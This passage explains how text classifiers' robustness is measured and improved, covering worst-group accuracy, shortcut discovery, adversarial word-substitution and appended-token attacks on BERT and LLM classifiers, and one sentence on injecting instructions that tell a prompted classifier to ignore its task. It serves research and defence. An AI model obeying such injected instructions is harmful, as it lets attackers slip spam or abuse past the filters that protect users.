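These figures also reveal what kind of mistake BERT made. With two labels, a classifier that gets exactly one review of a pair right has given both the same answer. If the 93.8% holds for the reviews that the experts edited, this happened in

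$$93.8 + 84.2 - 2 \times 77.8 = 22.4\%$$

of the pairs, which is practically all the pairs BERT didn't get fully right. The experts reversed the sentiment and BERT's answer stayed where it was. Reliance on the unedited words would produce this pattern. So would overlooking a subtle edit, and the score can't show which words BERT relied on.

Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A model's failure on one reveals a fault, but success doesn't rule out faults, because experts can try only a few of the possible edits. Making the edits is also slow, at one to three minutes each for most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits.

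### Worst-group accuracy

If the test examples are already labeled for an attribute such as "mentions a religion", researchers can compare groups of existing texts without editing them. For example, a toxicity classifier might correctly classify 95% of 900 comments that mention no identity but only 60% of 100 comments that do.

| Group | Comments | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity mentioned | 900 | 855 | 95% |
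| Identity mentioned | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

Overall accuracy is high because it weights each group's accuracy by the group's size, $A = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n} A_g$. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest group accuracy, $\min_g A_g$, whatever the group's size.

Each group should also be split by label, because accuracy over the whole group can hide errors on one label. Suppose that, of 100 comments that mention an identity, 80 are harmless and 20 are toxic, and the classifier gets 42 of the harmless ones and 18 of the toxic ones right. Its overall accuracy is 60%, but its accuracy is 90% on the toxic comments and only 52.5% on the harmless ones, almost half of which it flags as toxic.

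The usual test of this kind for text is CivilComments-WILDS, part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. Crowd workers marked 450,000 online comments for toxicity and mentions of demographic identities. Pairing each of eight identities with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups. The groups overlap, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes, so a comment about Muslim women counts under both "Muslim" and "female".

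Average and worst-group accuracy can rank methods in opposite orders. In *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ordinary training (ERM) had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava measured 92.6% average accuracy and 59.0% worst-group accuracy for BERT trained with ERM.

*WILDS* treats a high worst-group accuracy, relative to the average, as a sign that the classifier isn't associating an identity with toxicity. A low worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, BERT did worst on *toxic* comments that mention Christians, missing about 41% of them. It may have associated mentions of Christians with harmlessness. But a classifier trained mostly on harmless comments can miss many toxic ones regardless of whom they mention. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more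 of them without changing how the classifier uses identity. Comparing these results with those for toxic comments that mention no identity would help to separate the two explanations.

Accuracy estimates are noisier for small groups. The standard error for a group of $n_g$ examples with accuracy $A_g$ is $\sqrt{A_g(1-A_g)/n_g}$. When Ravuru and Srivastava divided MNLI test examples by label and negation, the smallest group had 87 examples. If the true accuracy on that group were 70%, the standard error would be about 5 points, so measured values from 60% to 80% would be unsurprising. Three training methods tied at 77.01% on this group because each got an average of 67 of the 87 examples right.

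Taking the lowest measured accuracy over many groups also biases the result downward. If 16 separate groups of 87 examples all had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 72% on average.

Measuring a classifier's performance by group also requires knowing which groups to compare. CivilComments-WILDS has annotations for religion but not for dialect, so its score can't show whether a classifier penalizes a dialect.

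### Finding shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, tries to find the groups and test the classifier without human annotation. It uses a language model to propose possible shortcuts, discards the weak ones with statistical tests, and edits real examples to test whether the classifier uses the rest.

In the first step, GPT-4o read 5,000 MNLI training examples in small batches, without their labels. It proposed surface patterns, each with a line of Python code that tests whether an example has the pattern. One rule tests whether the hypothesis contains a word like "no", "not" or "never". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the pattern's description and the examples. Removing faulty rules and duplicates reduced the 625 proposals to 172.

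UNMASK then counts how often each rule is true with each label and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of counts at least as lopsided as the observed ones if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, and about 26 would pass at the 5% level by luck alone. UNMASK corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values and accepts the $k$ smallest, where $k$ is the largest number for which

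$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is meant to keep false discoveries to at most about 5% of the accepted rules on average. The accepted rules must pass again on the 30% of examples held back, where the odds of the label must be at least 1.5 times as high when the rule is true as when it is false. UNMASK then ranks the rules by how strongly they are associated with the label, how many of its examples they cover and how precisely they predict it, and keeps the top ten.

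The top-ranked rule for MNLI was that the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no", which raised the odds of contradiction tenfold. The published coverage and precision imply that the tenfold estimate is based on about six of the 1,500 held-out examples, five of them contradictions.

To find out whether a classifier uses a rule, UNMASK makes counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the intended label. For the $n$ accepted edits, UNMASK averages the change in the probability of the associated label $y_k$ from the original $x_j$ to the edited version $x_j^{\text{cf}}$:

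$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[P_\theta(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - P_\theta(y_k \mid x_j)\right]$$

It counts the rule as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten rules and RoBERTa used six. Here are five of them, with changes that appear to be BERT's:

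| Rule | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Used | Used |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Used | Used |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Used | Used |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Used | Not confirmed |
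| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

BERT's confidence in "entailment" fell when GPT-4o removed shared words from ordinary MNLI examples, so its failure on HANS is unlikely to be due only to the test's artificial sentences.

The test didn't confirm that BERT uses the tenfold rule, but Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that BERT doesn't use it is too strong. The rule had only 27 distinct examples to test, and its average change was larger than the 6.8 points that were enough to confirm another rule. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of that size about two times in three. The evidence that RoBERTa doesn't use the rule with "no" or "none" is better, because 78 examples showed almost no change.

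The confirmed effects may be too large. If an example matched several rules, GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. Some edits also changed the meaning, and a human reviewer found that five of 50 accepted NLI edits no longer clearly had the original label. If the classifier's probability fell from near 100% to near zero on those five, they alone would account for an average fall of 10 points. The five were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely", so the real distortion is probably much smaller.

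A classifier can also lose confidence because the text is new to it or awkward. The original texts came from its training data, and Qwen3-32B checked the labels of the edited versions but not their fluency. Testing equally large edits that keep the pattern would show how much of the drop in confidence comes from unfamiliar or awkward text.

Tests on sentiment suggest that rewriting a text doesn't always reduce confidence. UNMASK found rules based on opinion words such as "terrible" and "superb" in two film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDb. It had enough examples to test five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDb, and confirmed none of them on BERT. The average changes were only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb.

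But these results don't show that the classifier had "learned to ignore" those words, as Ravuru and Srivastava put it. An IMDb review has about 230 words, so if it loses "terrible" and remains negative, other words still support the same label. A classifier could therefore use every opinion word in the review and still pass the test.

On CivilComments-WILDS, both models used all ten rules that UNMASK found. Six of the rules contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the benchmark's eight identities (all but "male" and "female"), although GPT-4o had not seen the identity annotations. The largest effect, 67 points on BERT, came from words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which of the confirmed rules are spurious. UNMASK also can't find shortcuts based on topic or style, because it is limited to patterns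 that a short piece of code can detect.

### Do the discovered rules help to repair a classifier?

If UNMASK has found real shortcuts, training against them should improve accuracy on examples where the shortcuts fail. For CivilComments-WILDS, Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules to define groups, then retrained only the classifier's last layer on balanced samples from those groups, a method called deep feature reweighting. For NLI, the best results came from a different method, which gives less weight to examples that a shortcut can solve.

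| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments-WILDS, worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| CivilComments-WILDS, worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |
| HANS, overall | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| HANS, overall | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% |

Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% on CivilComments-WILDS by reweighting with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups did about as well. BERT's average accuracy on the comments fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. On HANS, BERT made a large gain of 12.6 points but still got only 19% right where the subsequence rule fails.

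Simpler rules achieved much of the improvement on CivilComments-WILDS. With the same statistical filter and retraining, rules based on single words raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 68.2%. With another training method, single-word rules without the filter reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for UNMASK's rules. In that comparison, UNMASK's version was more accurate than the average of the simpler alternatives on all eight groups of harmless comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods' accuracies were within 0.6 points of one another, so their ranking by worst-group accuracy depended mostly on which group was the worst for each.

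## How much do small deliberate changes to a text alter the prediction?

Researchers made the edits in the previous section to learn which features a classifier uses. A spammer, by contrast, wants to get past a filter and will use any edit that changes its answer, as long as readers still understand the email. An *adversarial example* is a text altered to make a classifier mislabel it, without changing its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a case in which BERT correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it positive when "films" replaced "film".

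### What the attacker may do

A *threat model* is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and is allowed to do. A *white-box* attacker has the classifier's parameters, while a *black-box* attacker sees only its outputs and has to work by trial and error. Limiting the number of queries therefore makes a black-box attack harder.

The threat model also has to specify which edits count. Morris and colleagues list four constraints: the edit preserves the meaning, introduces no grammatical errors, changes few characters, and doesn't make a reader suspicious. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. A plagiarist needs correct grammar, but someone uploading a pirated document can make obvious edits because the people who download it don't mind.

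Let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of a text $x$, including $x$ itself. Ordinary evaluation averages the loss $\ell_\theta(x,y)$, while adversarial evaluation averages the worst loss in each set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell_\theta(x', y)$$

For images, an attacker can approximate this maximum by computing the gradient of the loss and changing every pixel slightly in that direction, since the result is still an image. A slightly changed word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word, so an attacker on text has to search through actual words. If each of 30 words has 10 permitted substitutes, the text has $11^{30}$ possible versions, or about $10^{31}$. Gradients still help the attacker guess which substitutions to try, but measuring the effect of each one requires running the classifier.

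The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of correctly classified texts for which the search finds an edit that changes the prediction. A search can miss such edits, so a low rate may mean either a robust classifier or a poor search.

### One word is often enough

TextFooler, an early and widely used attack from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaces the words that matter most to the prediction with near-synonyms. In *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024), Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues noticed that many successful attacks of this kind changed only one word. Adding "online", for example, repeatedly changed the prediction from business news to technology news.

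Researchers measured how often each of the roughly 30,000 words in BERT's vocabulary could change a correct prediction when it replaced any one word of a text. The average word could do this in 9% of news articles and 16% of film reviews. The top 0.1%, about 30 words, could do it in as many as 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews. Chandler's *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (MIT News, 2025) attributes almost half of all the reversals to these words, which is a different claim. The percentages include replacements that change a text's meaning, such as "terrible" for "wonderful", where the prediction ought to change.

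In the attack, Xu and colleagues tried only the 50 most effective words and required the edited text to remain similar to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. They also asked people whether the original labels still fit the edited texts.

| Attack on BERT | Success, news | Success, films | Label kept, news | Label kept, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 72.4% | 80% | 69% |
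| CLARE (several words) | 84.4% | 90.0% | 82% | 83% |
| One word | 82.7% | 93.5% | 87% | 93% |

Even without the edits that changed the label, the one-word attack succeeds on about 72% of the news articles and 87% of the film reviews. BERT's ordinary accuracy is 93.7% on the news dataset and 87.7% on the film reviews. The attack's success depends on choosing words deliberately, since an average word does little damage.

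Finding the 50 words in advance requires the classifier's gradients. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it, letting anyone use it with few queries.

### Do the edits keep the meaning?

The main objection to these results is that many published adversarial examples are bad paraphrases. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier that labels the new version negative is arguably right. The original evaluation of TextFooler used two judges per task. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether its edits preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". An older attack scored 2.70. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's edited texts had more errors than the originals.

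Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until the edits met human standards, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Most of the original success rate therefore came from lenient rules about what counts as a synonym. Valid attacks may still be able to exceed the lower rate, because strict automatic limits also reject some good paraphrases, and the team found that another search method did better than TextFooler's under equal limits.

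Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test with 378 participants and nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants disagreed with the official label on 28% of the adversarial texts and 11% of the unaltered ones, so the edits account for about 17 percentage points. They agreed with the official label on 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of those from CLARE and BAE, barely better than guessing between the two labels. TextFooler does better here than in Morris and colleagues' survey, probably because an edit can distort a review's meaning without reversing its sentiment.

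Participants also identified 60% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are impractical wherever people read the text. That seems too strong, because the questionnaire had told participants about computer-altered text and asked them to look for it, which people reading comments or email don't normally do. And someone posting an abusive comment may not care if it reads oddly, as long as it gets past the filter and its target understands it.

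Later benchmarks have people check the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues built *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE, 2021) by applying 14 attack methods to five language-understanding tasks. They dropped word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept a generated example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its original label. About 90% failed the annotator check, though some of those were probably valid, since people often disagree about unaltered texts too.

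ELECTRA-large averages 93.2 on the original tasks but scored 41.7 on AdvGLUE, below the roughly 47 that guessing would give. A score this low is possible because Wang and colleagues kept only generated examples that had already fooled three other models. ELECTRA's result therefore shows that different models share many weaknesses. It doesn't measure how many ordinary texts an attacker could alter successfully, and some of the examples are difficult sentences that people wrote from scratch.

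### Are larger models harder to fool?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their attacks appended a short string of tokens to the text instead of rewording it. A reader would notice the string, but it doesn't change whether an email is spam. This avoids most of the dispute over whether an attack changes the text's meaning, and they checked a sample by hand to confirm that the labels were still correct.

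Larger models resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In the newer Qwen2.5 family, larger models were somewhat harder to fool on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam. Giving the attacker more computation, however, raised the success rate smoothly.

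There is less evidence on prompted classifiers. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* reports average accuracies of 44% to 50% for two Llama-2 models and Mixtral on AdvGLUE++, an extension of AdvGLUE aimed at large language models. It didn't test them on the unedited texts, so we can't tell how much of the error the edits caused. Prompted classifiers also have a weakness that ordinary fine-tuned ones lack. They receive their instructions together with the text, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) points out that an attacker can add instructions to the text telling the model to ignore its task.

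### Training on adversarial examples

*Adversarial training* minimizes the worst-case loss instead of the ordinary one:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \;\max_{x' \in S(x_i)} \ell_\theta(x', y_i)$$

Since nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, developers run a fast attack during training and add the altered texts with their original labels. Xu and colleagues used gradients to pick a damaging one-word replacement for half of each batch of examples, and mixed random replacements into the rest. These are the results for BERT against their one-word attack:

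| Dataset | Attack success before | Random replacements only | Full defence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7% | 66.2% | 33.7% | 93.7% → 94.3% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5% | 84.2% | 61.8% | 87.7% → 87.5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1% | 77.9% | 68.8% | 80.6% → 79.3% |
| Hate speech | 92.1% | 89.2% | 64.4% | 94.5% → 93.7% |

The defence barely reduces accuracy, but outside news topics the attack still succeeds on more than 60% of texts. With a smaller version of BERT, the defence made no difference to the attack's success rate on one of the film-review datasets (73.2% before, 73.4% after). This is partly because robustness can fail to generalize from training texts to test texts. For BERT on MR, the share of text-and-word pairs that couldn't change the prediction rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts.

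Adversarial training can also teach a classifier to ignore words it should use. This can happen when an edit changes a text's meaning but not its label, such as replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" and keeping the label "positive". It may be why training on TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy in Morris and colleagues' experiments, while training on examples from the stricter version didn't.

Howe and colleagues found that, for every model size they tried, doubling the computation for both the attack and adversarial training raised the attack's success rate. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples but more computation to reach a given robustness, and the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, very large models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but this is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested.

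### What a certificate promises

Researchers test adversarial training against known attacks, but a better attack may appear later. *Certified robustness* instead requires a proof that no edit in $S(x)$ can change the prediction for a given text.

*Interval bound propagation* does this by tracking ranges instead of single numbers. For each word, take the lowest and highest value of every coordinate over the vectors of its permitted substitutes. Write the resulting range as a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns it into a range with

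$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying such rules layer by layer gives a range for each label's final score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the prediction is certified. The ranges also contain many vectors that belong to no permitted word, and they widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify predictions that no attack could change.

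*Randomized smoothing* treats the classifier as a black box. The system makes many copies of the text, hides a random selection of words in each, and returns the label that wins the vote. Suppose a comment has 30 words and each copy shows only three. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, the chance that a copy shows at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{30-d}{3}\Big/\binom{30}{3},$$

which is 10% for one word, 19% for two and 28% for three. The other copies are unaffected, so the attack can lower the winner's share of the vote by at most $\Delta$. If 70% of copies vote "toxic", at least 50.7% still do after any two replacements, and the prediction is certified for two words but not for three. In practice the system estimates the shares from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. It also has to run the classifier many times, and classifying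 from three words in 30 lowers accuracy.

A certificate guarantees that the prediction won't change, but the prediction can still be wrong. In the example above, the attacker may use any replacement words, so the certificate also covers edits that turn an insult into a compliment, where a good classifier should change its answer. The certificate covers only the edits in $S(x)$, so the calculation for two replaced words doesn't apply if the attacker inserts a word or rewrites the sentence.

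### Does this robustness carry over to new sources?

Deliberate edits are a narrow kind of covariate shift, since the edited texts come from what Li and colleagues describe as a region around the originals. A classifier that is robust to every edit in that region is also robust to natural variation within it, such as typos. But tweets differ from film reviews by more than small edits, so we can't infer a film review classifier's accuracy on tweets from its robustness near the training texts.

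Random noise is an intermediate case. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that making a neural network more robust to the smallest harmful perturbation provably makes it more robust to random noise. The reverse doesn't follow, because random changes are seldom the most harmful ones. In *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026) trained a RoBERTa classifier whose accuracy falls more slowly as they add noise to its word vectors. They call this out-of-distribution robustness, but they didn't test the classifier against an attacker or on text from a new source.

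Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, measured both kinds of robustness on the same classifiers. They trained RoBERTa for natural language inference on SNLI in five ways, then tested each version on datasets such as HANS and on SNLI examples edited by six automatic methods.

| Training | SNLI | HANS and similar sets | Edited SNLI, compared with SNLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
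| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.7% | – |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8% | 63.3% | Better |
| SNLI plus automatically altered copies | 87.2% | 63.1% | Better |
| Debiasing method | 81.8% | 63.4% | Better |
| The hardest 10% of SNLI | 62.6% | 65.8% | Worse |

In four of the five rows, the two kinds of robustness seem to improve together. In the last, they seem to conflict, and Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering the data hurts adversarial robustness. But the classifier trained on filtered data had already lost 27 points on unedited SNLI, so it was bound to do badly on edited SNLI too. An attack success rate would have separated this loss from any added sensitivity to the edits, because it counts only texts that the classifier first got right. Almost nine tenths of this classifier's advantage on the other sets also comes from just two of the three parts of HANS. The debiasing result is more informative.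 The debiased classifier did better on edited texts despite losing 8 points on the originals, so it must have become less sensitive to the edits.

HANS and the other sets in that column are artificial tests rather than text from new sources. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* instead used product reviews from an Indian online shop and medical diagnosis cases. It compared prompted models with and without steps that clean up or rewrite the input, and found no relation between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness for Llama-2-7b, a negative one for Llama-2-13b and a positive one for Mixtral. Each finding is based on three or four versions of one model. The negative relation is largely due to a single clean-up method, which raised Llama-2-13b's accuracy on the reviews from 75.7% to 80.5% but lowered it from 77.4% to 58.3% on one of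 the two adversarial benchmarks.

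## Which training methods make classifiers more robust?

Adversarial training prepares a classifier for the kinds of edits its developer simulates. Other methods target spurious correlations, mostly by adding information that ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) doesn't use.

| Method | What the developer must know | What changes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Minimizes the largest group loss instead of the average loss |
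| Just Train Twice | The groups of a small validation set | Gives more weight to examples that a first model got wrong |
| Deep feature reweighting | The groups of a small balanced set | Refits only the last layer |
| Invariant risk minimization | The environment of every training example | Penalizes features whose best weight differs between environments |
| Counterfactual data | Which feature is spurious, and how to edit it | Adds edited texts with correct labels |

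### Minimizing the largest group loss

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the largest group loss. Keeping the largest group loss low therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions. The developer has to assign each training example to a group, but the trained classifier doesn't require group labels for new texts.

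In the earlier example, a shortcut token agrees with the label in 90% of texts and the genuine signal agrees in 80%. If the texts are split into two groups by whether the token agrees with the label, any weight on the token lowers the loss of the group where it agrees and raises the loss of the other. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest when the token's weight is zero.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives a training algorithm that keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After computing a loss $\ell_g$ on a group, it multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell_g}$, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and scales the network's update by the group's new weight. Groups with high losses gain weight until the network improves on them. Training takes less than 5% longer than with ERM.

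They tested it on BERT and MNLI, with six groups defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, until the network fits the training set | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until the network fits the training set | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling from each group, stopped early | 81.2% | 64.8% |
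| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

In the first two rows, BERT classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in its worst group. The largest training loss of any group was already close to zero, so group DRO could barely reduce it. The low test accuracy came from poor generalization within the small groups. Stopping training early prevents BERT from memorizing those groups. Group DRO then raises worst-group accuracy by 11 points and lowers average accuracy by 1.4 points.

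Sampling the groups equally is simpler, but here it did worse than ERM. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, makes up less than 1% of the training set, so sampling all six groups equally uses each of its examples about 23 times as often as ERM does. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO instead raises a group's weight only while its loss remains high.

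A developer without group labels might try to guard against every distribution close to the training distribution. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that, for a common definition of "close", this yields the classifier that is best on the training distribution. In the simplest case, the loss counts errors. The worst nearby distribution then has as much weight as allowed on the misclassified examples, and that amount depends only on the number of errors. The classifier with the fewest training errors is therefore also the best in the worst case. Groups avoid this result because they restrict which examples can gain weight together.

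That restriction also limits the protection, because someone has to suspect roughly the right attribute. In additional experiments, however, Sagawa and colleagues found that somewhat inaccurate groups can be good enough.

### Learning from a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids labelling the groups of the training set. The developer first trains a model with ERM, stopping before it memorizes the data, and collects the set $E$ of training examples it gets wrong. A second model then minimizes

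$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_\theta(x_i,y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_\theta(x_i,y_i), \qquad \lambda > 1.$$

If the first model relies on a shortcut, its errors are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. In the 90/80 example, the first model always follows the token and is wrong on the 10% of texts where the token disagrees with the label. Multiplying the weight of those texts by $\lambda$ changes the token's odds of agreeing with the label from 9 to $9/\lambda$, while the signal's odds stay at 4. At $\lambda = 9$, the token carries no information and the second model has to use the signal.

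For any $\lambda$ between 2.25 and 36, the classifier's answers follow the signal. Above 36, the token predicts the opposite label more reliably than the signal predicts the correct one, so the best classifier for the reweighted data treats the token as evidence against the label it used to indicate. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the strength of the shortcut, which is unknown, so *Just Train Twice* still uses a small validation set with group labels.

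The method reduces reliance on whatever the first model used, spurious or not. If the first model had followed the genuine signal, its errors would be the 20% of texts where that signal points to the wrong label, and $\lambda = 4$ would make the signal uninformative. Mislabelled examples cause a similar problem, because a good first model disagrees with their labels and the second stage then gives them more weight. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) describes a variant of DRO with the same weakness, which needs no groups and trains on the $k$ largest losses in each batch.

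Balancing the classes can also help. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites earlier findings that ERM can do better on the groups it handles poorly if the developer discards examples from the larger classes or samples all classes equally. This requires only class labels, so it is a sensible baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Retraining only the last layer

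A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the genuine features and given them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found this in image classifiers, which had learned features of both the object and the background. It proposes *deep feature reweighting*. The developer trains the network with ERM on all the data, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set $B$ in which every group is equally common. Write $h(x)$ for the frozen vector of a text:

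$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \ell\big(w \cdot h(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big)$$

In a balanced set, the token agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds are zero and the best classifier ignores it. With two labels and vectors of 768 numbers, typical of the BERT family, the new layer has only 769 parameters, so a fairly small set can be enough to fit it. Ravuru and Srivastava used this method to raise worst-group accuracy on toxic comments by 13 and 16 points.

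A developer with no separate balanced set can split the training data. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained the features on one part and the classification layer on the other, and reports that this compares well with group DRO and *Just Train Twice* on images and text. The split matters because a network's vectors for texts it has memorized separate the labels better than its vectors for new texts would.

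Retraining the last layer cannot recover information that the frozen vectors lack. Simplicity bias may have kept the network from learning a complex feature. A network can also compute a feature in its middle layers and lose it in later layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained a classifier on features selected from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

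### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) doesn't require the developer to name the shortcut. It requires training data from at least two environments in which the shortcut's strength differs. The aim is to find features $\Phi$ for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde w} R^e(\tilde w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e,$$

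where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Solving this exactly is impractical, because every candidate $\Phi$ requires a separate optimization in each environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) replaces the condition with a penalty. Multiply all of the classifier's scores by a number $w$. If the scores suit an environment, then $w = 1$ is best there and the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero. The practical version, IRMv1, minimizes

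$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right], \qquad \frac{\partial R^e}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}^e\big[z\,(\sigma(z)-y)\big],$$

where $z$ is the score of a text and $y$ its label (0 or 1).

Suppose a token agrees with the label in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in another, while a genuine signal agrees in 80% of texts in both. If the classifier uses a single feature with weight $a$, and that feature agrees with the label in a share $p$ of texts, the derivative is $a(\sigma(a) - p)$. If $a$ is nonzero, the derivative is zero only when $a$ equals the feature's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

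| Feature | Best weight, first environment | Best weight, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Token | ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 | ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 |
| Signal | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 | ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 |

One weight suits the signal in both environments, but no weight other than zero suits the token. ERM can't exploit this difference. In the pooled data the token agrees with the label in 80% of texts, exactly like the signal, so ERM gives each of them a weight of 1.39. The penalty separates the two:

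| Weights | Sum of the two losses | Derivatives | Total with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1.39, token 1.39 (ERM) | 0.75 | +0.065, −0.065 | 1.60 |
| Signal 0, token 1.39 | 1.00 | +0.139, −0.139 | 4.84 |
| Signal 1.39, token 0 | 1.00 | 0, 0 | 1.00 |

The ERM classifier is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, so the signs are opposite. It has the lowest total at $\lambda = 0$, but at $\lambda = 100$ the classifier that uses only the signal has a lower total. The exact minimum at $\lambda = 100$ still gives the token about a third of the signal's weight, which is too little to change any answer. If the token then always indicates the wrong label, the signal alone is still right in 80% of texts. The ERM classifier is right in about 40%, because its two features cancel out whenever the signal is right.

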